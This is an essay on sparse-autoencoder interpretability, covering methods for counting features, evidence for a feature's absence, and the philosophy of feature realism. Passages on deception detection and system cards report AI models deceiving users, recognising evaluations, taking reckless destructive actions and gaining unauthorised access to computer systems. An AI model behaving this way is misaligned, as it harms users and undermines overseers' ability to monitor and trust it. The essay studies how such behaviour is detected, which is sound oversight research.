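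The *Dirichlet process mixture* is a statistical model that allows unlimited components and assigns a probability to each number of clusters in the data. Biologists have used it to count animal populations, for example to estimate the number of impala populations from the genes of 216 animals. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that when the data come from a finite number of components, the probability the model assigns to the true number generally doesn't approach 1 as the sample grows. In simulations, the model tended to add tiny extra clusters.

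The cause is the model's prior. When the concentration parameter is 1, the prior probability that all *n* points belong to one cluster is 1/*n*. The prior probability that one point is alone and the rest are together is 1/(*n* − 1), which is slightly higher. However much data there is, the model therefore still gives a fair amount of probability to splitting off a stray point.

Miller and Harrison call this a misapplication, because the model was designed to estimate the overall distribution of the data, which it does very well. Counting features with a sparse autoencoder may be a similar misapplication.

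A model that puts a probability directly on each finite number of components finds the true number if it assumes exactly the right shape for them. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the shape is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of every finite number goes to zero as the data grow. They generated points from a single distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, then fitted mixtures of bell curves to samples of 50 to 10,000. The estimated number kept rising, because several bell curves of different widths fit the true shape better than one. Contaminating 1% of otherwise well-behaved data had the same effect.

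The same thing happened with real data. On measurements of gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model's estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with a sample of 100 cells but exceeded it with larger samples. If the researcher caps the number of components, the estimate typically settles at the cap.

That last result resembles what happens with dictionaries, where extra latents can also compensate for noise or for a curved feature. A count of latents that grows with width or with the amount of training text is therefore weak evidence that there are many features.

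One response is to decide in advance how much misfit to tolerate. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, measure how badly each fitted component matches the data assigned to it, $D_k$, and choose the smallest *K* that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ D_k-\rho)$$

where ρ is the tolerance. Misfit below ρ costs nothing, so small errors of shape no longer attract extra components. They prove that the method finds the true number as the data grow if ρ matches the real misfit and every smaller number fits clearly worse. The proof also covers *matrix factorisation*, in which each observation is a sum of several components, as in a dictionary. The user still has to supply ρ or a way of estimating it.

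### Well-separated groups

Despite these failures, the number of clusters can sometimes be recovered. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) study the method that Miller and Harrison criticised, but estimate the concentration parameter from the data, as users normally do. They prove that the method then finds the true number for a class of components with limited range, as long as the components don't overlap. With the parameter fixed, it fails even on these data. The guarantee covers a fairly narrow class, but in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026), a related model for rankings found the correct three clusters in 26 of 30 simulated data sets of one kind and 28 of 30 of another.

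Kleinberg's conflict can also disappear if the data have wide enough gaps between clusters. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means then satisfies all three of his conditions, though the paper describes these gaps as very large.

Estimating the number of clusters becomes difficult again when they are crowded. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports tests on data sets of 200 points, with one to ten clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius 6. Neighbouring centres are 10.4 apart with three clusters but only 3.7 apart with ten. The paper's own method and the *gap statistic*, which compares the fit with that on data without clusters, both reliably recovered the number of clusters when it was small. When it was large, both gave too few, and the gap statistic often reported just one. Statistical methods can therefore find too few clusters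 as well as too many.

### What a network adds

After discarding the unstable answers, a statistician has no further evidence for choosing between two groups and six in the worked data set. If the points were a network's activations, a researcher could move an activation from one corner of a triangle to another and run the later layers to see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, but moving the activation to the other broad group does change it, then the six subgroups are a pattern in the activations that the network ignores, at least for that output.

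If moving between corners does change the output, the size of the change can help to decide between five features and six. If the network represents corner and broad group separately, and the later layers are close to linear, the same move between corners should have about the same effect in both groups. Different effects would be evidence for six separate states. All these descriptions reconstruct the points equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

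Interventions have already contradicted the evidence from activations in this way. Braun and colleagues found that GPT-2 barely uses a direction along which its layer 10 activations vary a great deal. Clustering those activations would have given no reason to discount that variation.

Researchers can also check some groupings outside neural networks. Biologists, for example, often define species by which animals interbreed, and can sometimes check a grouping based on genes or body shape against that definition. But they seldom have data on interbreeding, and they can't set an animal's traits at will. A researcher studying a network can set any activation to any value and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

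The researcher still has to set a tolerance, however, by deciding how large an effect must be to count. Most changes to an activation probably alter the output at least a little, so someone who counted every detectable difference would find more features as the measurements improved, just as Cai and colleagues' model found more components in larger samples. The exact tolerance matters little if a wide gap separates large effects from negligible ones, as in the worked example, where penalties of 0.01 and 0.9 both give six clusters. The weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B seem to have such a gap, but the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably doesn't, since nothing obvious marks where one feature would end and the next begin.

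## Concluding that a feature is absent

A researcher who can't say how many features a network has may still want to know whether it has a particular one. Suppose someone hoping to catch a model that misleads its users searches a dictionary for a latent that tracks deception, and reports finding none. A successful search would at least have produced a latent that other people could test, but this result might mean that the network has no such feature, that the dictionary didn't capture it, or that the researcher's search missed it.

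### What "no deception feature" could mean

The sentence could be a claim of *network absence*, that the network has no such feature. It could be a claim of *dictionary absence*, that the dictionary has no latent for it. Or it could be a claim of *silence*, that the dictionary has a suitable latent but it didn't fire on the texts the researcher examined. These claims depend on different choices:

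| Claim | Choices it depends on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Network absence | None about the dictionary, but the researcher has to say what would count as the feature, and in which layers | A probe or intervention that finds the feature in the activations |
| Dictionary absence | Width, L0, seed, layer, training text and the method of labelling latents | A latent that the researcher overlooked or labelled badly |
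| Silence | The texts, the latent's firing threshold, and the settings that affect absorption | One text in the sample on which the latent fires |

Absence from the network is the hardest kind to establish. Shi and colleagues count a network as representing a feature if some decoder can predict the feature better with the activations than without them, so showing that it is absent means ruling out every decoder. In their example, a single dimension stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as the first minus the second. A linear regression can't explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. If each is present 5% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU explains about 95%. A linear decoder can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

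Network absence isn't plausible for deception in general, because a model that can summarise a novel about a con artist must represent deception somehow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but its team warned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. People who ask about a deception feature usually want to know whether the model represents its own behaviour as deceptive while it misleads someone. That is closer to asking whether a feature is silent on particular transcripts.

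Although a dictionary is a finite list, searching it by label can miss the right latent. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If a dictionary had both but no latent labelled "deception", it would be odd to report that it had no deception latent. Splitting makes this mistake more likely, because a search for a general latent will fail if the dictionary has only its more specific replacements.

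A latent can also match a feature and still fail to fire when the feature is present, as the latent for S-words did on "short". Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features, each of which had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.90). In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

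Researchers seldom know how often this happens in a language model. Anthropic's team found it much harder to measure whether a latent fires on all the text that fits its label than to measure whether the text it fires on fits the label. As a basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and that latent was the most active every time. It is hard to think of an equally clear test for deception.

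### The London boroughs

The same team also checked how many concepts a dictionary covers when the model plainly knows them. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. The team looked for a latent for each borough in its largest dictionary and found one for only about 60%. The search had three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that names the concept, and record which latents fire on the last token.
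2. Take the five that fire most strongly, and have Claude describe the text on which each one fires.
3. Have a person judge whether any description specifically picks out the concept. For Richard Feynman, a description that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would fail, and one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

A borough could fail this test because its latent ranked sixth or got a vague description, so the search's 60% success rate may understate the dictionary's coverage. The network may also have no single feature for some boroughs. The team points out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A network could represent Lewisham in the same way.

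Still, one needs a success rate to interpret a failed search. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that the network has the feature, and *s* the probability that the search would find it if so. If the search never finds a latent for a feature the network lacks, the probability that the network has the feature after a failed search is

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If a researcher starts at even odds that the network has the feature, and the search would find it 60% of the time if present, finding nothing should lower the researcher's confidence to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. This is some evidence that the feature is absent, but it is far from conclusive. A researcher who started at 90% should still be 78% confident that the network has the feature. For a failed search to lower even odds to 5%, its success rate would need to be about 95%.

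The 60% figure for boroughs doesn't apply to other concepts, because the chance of finding a latent depends heavily on how common the concept is. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They checked whether each dictionary had a latent for each concept, and compared the results with how often the concept's name appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached a level slightly below the inverse of the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens.

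Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were live, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the team would expect to need around a billion live latents. A researcher who reports a failed search should therefore give the number of live latents as well as the width. Even that number is approximate for rare concepts, because a latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing on a sample of 10 million. Some latents counted as dead may just fire rarely.

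The rule is also difficult to apply to deception. The team chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can name and counted the word, but a word count can't show how often a model represents itself as misleading its user. If this happens mainly when the model is working as an agent, ordinary web text might give a dictionary almost no examples of it to train on. The choice of training text could then matter more than the dictionary's width.

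### The part a dictionary can't rebuild

Another clue to what a dictionary misses is the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using Google DeepMind's public dictionaries with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give the curve they fitted to the unexplained fraction of the variance at width *m*:

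$$0.186+2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

This comes to about 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at a million. The first term is constant and the second shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, so if the curve is right, no dictionary of this kind, however wide, will leave less than 18.6% of the variance unexplained.

That floor is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a dictionary wide enough to reach it. The public dictionaries for this layer have between 16,384 and about a million latents, and the unexplained fraction is still falling at the top of that range. A plain power law with no floor, drawn through the fitted curve's values at those two widths, would differ from the curve by only about 0.01 at 131,072 latents. At a billion latents, the plain power law would give an unexplained fraction of 0.12 and the fitted curve 0.19. Gao and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for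 a floor, because they found that a power law plus a constant best fitted their own measurements. But the floor's exact value depends on the trend continuing, and probably also on the number of active latents.

Some of the 22% unexplained variance may also be error that the autoencoder introduces, so the figure doesn't show that 22% of the features are missing. Engels and his co-authors used a linear map to predict each dictionary's error from the original activation. As the dictionaries widened at a fixed L0, the part of the error that the map predicted shrank and the rest stayed roughly constant. They think the predictable part contains features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that much of the rest is error the autoencoder introduces. Consistent with this, a dictionary trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part,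 and its latents were slightly less interpretable.

Both parts matter, though, because adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The J-lens experiments also showed that a small part of an activation can matter a great deal for a particular task. The dictionary could therefore easily leave out a feature that drives some rare behaviour.

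Wider dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as narrower ones, which is the most useful result for judging claims of absence. Multiplying a narrow dictionary's error by a constant predicted much of the token-to-token variation in a wide dictionary's error. This matters when a researcher tries a second dictionary after a failed search. If the two searches were independent and each had a 60% chance of finding a feature that was present, two failures would lower the probability that the feature exists from 50% to about 14%. If the second search finds only a tenth of what the first missed, two failures lower it only to about 26%. Wider dictionaries do add novel latents, so a second search is worth doing, but its failure is weaker evidence of absence than a failure by an unrelated method with the same success rate.

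### Probes for a concept named in advance

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a method unrelated to dictionaries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to studying a network. In *reverse engineering*, which includes the use of dictionaries, researchers divide the network into parts and then try to determine what each part does. In *concept-based interpretability*, they start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, usually with a probe trained on labelled examples.

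Probes seem to detect known concepts better than dictionaries do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B with classifiers trained on a dictionary's latents, using 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The latents added no predictive power, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, conditions that might have favoured the dictionary. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that four simple methods, including a probe and just asking a language model, beat a dictionary at detecting 500 concepts in synthetic text.

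Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that a dictionary's reconstruction is less informative than the activation it came from, which puts a classifier given only the reconstruction at a disadvantage. For a concept named in advance, a failed probe on the activations is therefore usually better evidence that the network lacks the concept than a failed search through the dictionary's latents.

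A failed probe still doesn't prove that a feature is absent. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, or on the wrong kind. For instance, a probe trained on fictional characters who lie might miss a model that lies to its user. A successful probe can also mislead, because it may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as an evasive tone. To rule out the simplest explanations for a failure, a researcher can train probes in the same way, on the same number of examples, for similar concepts that the model certainly represents. If those probes fail too, the original failure is uninformative.

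However, nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, so Peng, Movva and colleagues still recommend dictionaries for discovering concepts. For example, researchers trained a dictionary on news headlines and used it to find concepts that predict how many readers engage with a headline. The usual response to the negative results has been more pessimistic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

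Dictionaries are most needed for unexpected concepts, but nobody can measure a search's success rate on concepts they don't expect. A researcher can test a search on London boroughs because a list of them exists. "We found nothing worrying that we hadn't thought of" is therefore the weakest claim of absence a dictionary can support, even if a dictionary is the best tool for finding such concepts.

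### What system cards claim

Companies publish *system cards* that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic's now include evidence from inside the model. For the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that it is being tested, and measured how its behaviour changed. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes dictionary latents as "practical tools" for investigating the model. For the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used latents associated with transgressive actions, among other methods.

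The feature-based findings that Anthropic highlights are mostly claims of presence. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Dictionaries support this kind of claim best. If a latent with a well-tested label fires at the right moment, it doesn't matter how many other latents the dictionary lacks. A claim that the model was not aware would depend on every choice that defines the dictionary's vantage point. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the dictionary for Mythos Preview covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and came from a snapshot taken after pretraining.

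The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to a claim of absence. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its scoring scheme. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that a state such as evaluation awareness is "absent from the readouts". Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does, and scores of 6 or higher mean it is connected to a particular choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

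The phrase "absent from the readouts" rightly limits the claim to what the tools showed. But the published figure covers only scores of 6 and above. The other 57% includes transcripts with no sign of awareness, some with weak signs, and some where the model was aware but didn't act on it. It therefore overstates the share without evaluation awareness by an unknown amount. cheema complains that the prevalence is unclear for this sort of reason, and that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

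When Anthropic does claim that something is absent, the claim is usually about behaviour, and the company tends to word it as a report of a search. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it writes that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses probability in words, calling severe undetected misalignment "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, the way the current ones were trained and an assessment of their alignment. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This reasoning resembles the calculation for a failed search, where the background evidence sets the starting odds and the assessment adjusts them. But without an estimate of how often the assessment would miss a misaligned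 model, readers can't check the size of the adjustment.

The best model for wording a claim that a feature is absent comes from a search of transcripts rather than features. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a fourth because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and reported finding the four known cases again and no others as severe. Readers learn where Anthropic looked, how it searched, and whether its method could find cases it already knew about.

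Four known cases are a very small test, though. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. So the result makes success rates much below 50% unlikely, but it is consistent with both 60% and 99%.

### Wording a claim of absence

Researchers who claim that a feature is absent should specify whether they mean that the network lacks it, that the dictionary has no latent for it, or that an existing latent did not activate. They should report the model version, the layer, the number of live latents, L0, the training text, the texts searched and what would have counted as the feature. Most importantly, they should report how often the same search finds comparable features known to be present.

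Suppose a team mixes 200 transcripts in which a model deceives someone on instruction into 1,800 ordinary ones. Deception-related latents fire on 150 of the 200 and on none of the 1,800. The team could report that, at this layer and with this dictionary, the latents detected 75% of the instructed deception and did not fire on any ordinary transcript. It would be false to say that the model has no deception feature, since the latents fired, and the results come nowhere near showing that the model does not deceive.

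They could also put an upper limit on how much deception they might have missed. If the ordinary transcripts are a random sample, flagging none of 1,800 means, with 95% confidence, that the search would flag fewer than about 1 in 600 such transcripts. Since the search catches only 75% of cases, deception of this kind occurs in fewer than about 1 in 450. That limit applies only to deception that the model represents in the same way as the deception the team asked for. A model that deceives on its own initiative might represent it differently, so the team should state that assumption next to the number.

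## Whether the position reduces to instrumentalism or relativism

Anyone who says that a network lacks a feature assumes there is a fact about the network that they could get wrong. Critics of perspectivism doubt that the view can keep this assumption. Some think it is instrumentalism under another name, and some think it leads to relativism, on which claims are true only relative to a standpoint. Others think it is ordinary realism, stated modestly.

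### If the right list depends on purpose

Applied to features, the charge of instrumentalism goes like this:

1. Which list of features is right depends on what someone wants it for.
2. A list that is right for a purpose is just a list that serves the purpose well.
3. So calling the features on the list real adds nothing to calling the list useful.

Margaret Morrison makes much the same argument about the nucleus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object and predicts some things well, although physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object. A perspectivist would have to say that the nucleus is classical from one perspective and quantum from another. Morrison thinks this means only that each model is useful for certain data.

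According to the encyclopedia, this probably doesn't refute Giere, because Morrison assumes that the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model, and Giere likely wouldn't grant that. But a perspectival realist who denies that things have such properties has very little left to be a realist about.

In *Perspectival modeling*, Massimi replies that the argument from inconsistent models has hidden premises. The review of her 2022 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews names two: that an accurate model must match its target part by part, and that a model's claims are true because the target has the essential properties the model ascribes to it. Without these premises, physicists can use the liquid-drop model to reason about fission without believing that the nucleus is a drop. This explains how a false picture can lead to true conclusions, but not which conclusions to trust, which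 physicists learn from other models and from measurements.

For networks, the weak step in reducing the position to instrumentalism or relativism is the claim that an explanation is right simply because it serves a purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors. Once those choices are made, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. Someone who wants to filter out base64 and someone who wants to predict the next digit ask different questions, but neither decides which explanation best answers their question.

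An instrumentalist can accept this too, since whether a prediction succeeds is also a matter of fact. But if Gemma really uses a direction for words that start with S, the direction should help predict what Gemma does with new words, new prompts and edits that nobody had in mind when choosing it. An instrumentalist, who thinks the direction is only a convenient summary, has no particular reason to expect this.

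It also matters whose purposes a distinction serves. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a pragmatist view on which a good representation captures the differences that matter for a system's own goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to represent where its prey is, not every particle of it. The paper is about how animals and networks represent the world, but the same idea applies to features. If a distinction is useful to the network, that is a fact about the network, whether or not the distinction is useful to the person studying it.

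### If every vantage point has its own features

The second charge is relativism:

1. Each dictionary's list is correct from its own vantage point.
2. Some of these lists contradict each other.
3. Nothing outside all the vantage points determines which list is wrong.
4. So contradictory lists are all correct, and no list can be mistaken.

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, distinguishes the claim that people can know only perspectival facts from the claim that there are no other facts. Only the second makes contradictory feature lists all correct. Giere told Chakravartty that he preferred something like the first, but on that view a list used to audit a model could be wrong without anyone being able to find out.

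Chakravartty thinks that conflicts between models support neither claim. The Mercator map projection shows the shapes of land masses fairly well and their relative sizes badly, and the Peters projection does the opposite. Anyone who says this assumes that the land masses have shapes and sizes that don't depend on the projection. Similarly, salt dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated. It would be more sensible to say that salt has a single disposition, which shows itself in some conditions and not in others, than to say that it is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Chakravartty reads conflicting models in the same way, as descriptions of how one thing behaves in different conditions.

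If claims about features only describe how a particular encoder responds to activations, the contradiction over "Lily" disappears. The name activated the latent for female words in a 300-latent dictionary but not in a 1,000-latent one, and both results are facts about passing the same activations through different encoders. But it is just as much a fact, from any perspective, that a dictionary of random directions responds to an activation with particular latents. We may learn little about the network from facts of this kind. When salt fails to dissolve, a chemist learns something about the salt because the chemist knows what the water contributed. A dictionary contributes a lot to which latents activate, so researchers have to separate its contribution from the network's.

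The perspectival realist avoids relativism only if a dictionary can be wrong about the network and someone can detect the error. Partly random dictionaries are a good test of this.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three controls, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary in the main comparison had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. In the *frozen-decoder* control, the latents' directions were random, and training could change only which tokens they fired on. In the *frozen-encoder* control, the encoder directions, which help determine when a latent fires, were random, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In the *soft-frozen* control, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

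They first tested how well a language model could describe the latents. The model read up to 15 texts on which a latent fired strongly and wrote a short description. A second copy then used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated the latent, where half of them did. Random guessing would score 0.5. The trained dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

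Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had already found something similar in BERT, an older language model. People saw patterns about as often in the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction as in those that most strongly activated a single neuron, and much less often in sentences picked at random. This is probably because the model gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common. The pattern doesn't show that the direction is a unit of the network, though the pattern itself is real.

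The other tests separated the dictionaries more, as these results for one design show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classification from one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely better than making no edit. In a later layer, every dictionary scored about 0.5, including the trained one, so the test couldn't distinguish them there.

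The soft-frozen result is the awkward one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of falling close enough to any given feature for the latent to reach it. They conclude that the usual scores can't certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features, though they don't condemn sparse autoencoders as such. However, a latent can carry part of a feature without matching it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of

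$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen dictionary is closer to a partly trained dictionary than to a random one. That doesn't explain everything, because the editing score was still 0.68 when the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31.

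A stricter editing test counts how many latents have to change, since changing all of them can turn one activation into another. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* applies this test to a task in which GPT-2 predicts which of two names comes next. With a dictionary built from labelled examples, swapping one latent for another gave the intended prediction more than 80% of the time. Dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences did worse, but some of the edits could be made by changing up to six latents. Dictionaries of the same kind with frozen random directions did much worse than the trained ones.

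So this test can detect a bad vantage point, even one that wasn't meant to be bad. Ordinary dictionaries trained on general web text did only about as well as the frozen ones, and often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. The researchers didn't tune their dictionaries exhaustively, and the result concerns one task. Still, somebody who wanted to edit names in those sentences would have gained little from the general-purpose dictionary's learned directions.

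Dictionaries can also agree and be wrong. In one component of GPT-2, the repeated name and the non-repeated name affect the prediction by similar amounts. But across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the dictionaries learned clear latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the directions for the non-repeated names, more latents for the repeated names appeared. Someone who trusted agreement across widths would have wrongly concluded that this component barely represents the repeated name.

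A perspectival realist therefore needs checks that a dictionary can fail even when its latents are easy to describe and other dictionaries agree with it. One check is to compare the dictionary with random directions, and another is to run the whole analysis on a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper applies the second check to a BERT with random weights, and a simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the network's activations better than chance.

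A perspective that gives the same picture regardless of the network's training isn't a perspective on what the network has learned. Comparing the real network with randomised versions tests for this and takes little compute. If the real network's result beats the results from 20 randomised versions, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%.

### If only the shared part is real

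Adding such checks makes the third charge more pressing:

1. A perspectival realist counts as real only what holds up from many vantage points.
2. Whatever holds up in this way doesn't depend on any one of them.
3. Ordinary realists already believe in things of this kind, and agree that each instrument shows only some of them.
4. So the position is ordinary realism with modest claims about how much anyone knows.

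Reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raise this objection against Massimi. They argue that the lawlike dependencies that make her view realist stay the same across perspectives, while communities vary in how they justify their claims and group phenomena. An antirealist could accept both kinds of variation. The reviewers conclude that her view is realist only where it isn't perspectival.

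Massimi answers partly that her question is about knowledge and not about what exists. She also thinks that a realist who picks one model as the true one can't explain why scientists need the others.

For features, the charge seems right, and accepting it means giving up less than one might expect, because ordinary realism does not require a single list. According to *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, Chakravartty later defended "pluralism about packaging", on which scientists may consistently group the same things into different packages for different predictions or explanations. Potochnik similarly suggests that science may give us knowledge of patterns that phenomena share in some respects, and not of kinds that wholly belong together. Applied to networks, either view still contradicts the finite-set reading, so a real disagreement remains even if we drop the word "perspectival".

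### Patterns and compression

Daniel Dennett faced a similar problem about beliefs, which some philosophers take to be real states in the head and others take to be a convenient way of predicting what people do. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

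One of his illustrations is a picture of alternating black and white blocks in which some of the dots have the wrong colour. Suppose there are 900 dots, so that listing them takes 900 bits. Someone could instead send a short description of the blocks and then a list of the exceptions. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about

$$900\,\big(-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

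bits. This is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10% are and 730 if 25% are. At 50% it is 900, so the description saves nothing and there is no pattern left.

This is a good answer to the charge of instrumentalism. The description is useful because of how the dots are arranged, and it would have been shorter than the list even if nobody had ever looked. Dennett also allows that two people may see different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both may predict well, and there need not be a further fact about which of them is right. This is close to the interest-relative reading, except that a pattern exists only if it shortens the description of the data, whatever anyone's interests are.

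Compression ranks the Gemma dictionaries more clearly than the descriptions did. The dictionaries have the same width and number of active latents, so describing an activation takes about the same number of bits with each, but the trained dictionary leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, the soft-frozen one 21% and the frozen decoder 43%.

Dennett's standard isn't enough for features, though. The choice of code can change which list is shortest, as with the coloured shapes. A pattern in the activations can also be real while the network ignores it, as GPT-2 mostly does with the large variation at layer 10. For features, we need to compress both the activations and how the network responds to changes in them.

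Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi also tie structure to compression, but they are more thoroughly realist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own outputs, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation faithful if the intermediate activations it implies match the network's at each layer. Two explanations could predict the same outputs but differ in faithfulness, so an explanation has more to get right than its predictions. They admit that their project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

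Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue convincingly that a network has internal workings for an explanation to match, but their argument is less convincing about lists of features. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes both reconstruct every activation exactly, so they match the network equally well by this definition. Even if the network's own explanation is unique, as they argue, a unique series of computations could still have several accurate descriptions in terms of features.

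### When only one list fits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". Suppose a researcher has chosen some questions *q* about a network, and how often each one matters. If the network's true answer is *a*(*q*) and an explanation *e* gives the answer $S_e(q)$, the explanation's average error is

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D\big(a(q),\,S_e(q)\big)\Big]$$

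where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The problem is *identifiable* if exactly one of the explanations under consideration has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees don't matter.

The six-latent and nine-latent lists both reconstruct the nine coloured shapes with zero error, so the problem isn't identifiable from those shapes alone. An activation with a blueness of 1.5 and a squareness of 1 does distinguish the lists. The six-latent list can describe it, but no combination of the nine composed latents can, because they always supply as much colour as shape. The six-latent list also predicts that the extra blueness will affect the output the same way for a square as for a circle. If running the rest of the network confirms this, there is a reason to prefer the six-latent list.

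When some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping some questions can never reduce the number of explanations that answer the rest exactly. This counts against the idea that purposes determine the list of features, because a narrow purpose usually leaves more lists tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations, and a cautious realist could then believe whatever they agree on. Only ties that remained after researchers had tried a wide range of interventions would support the interest-relative reading.

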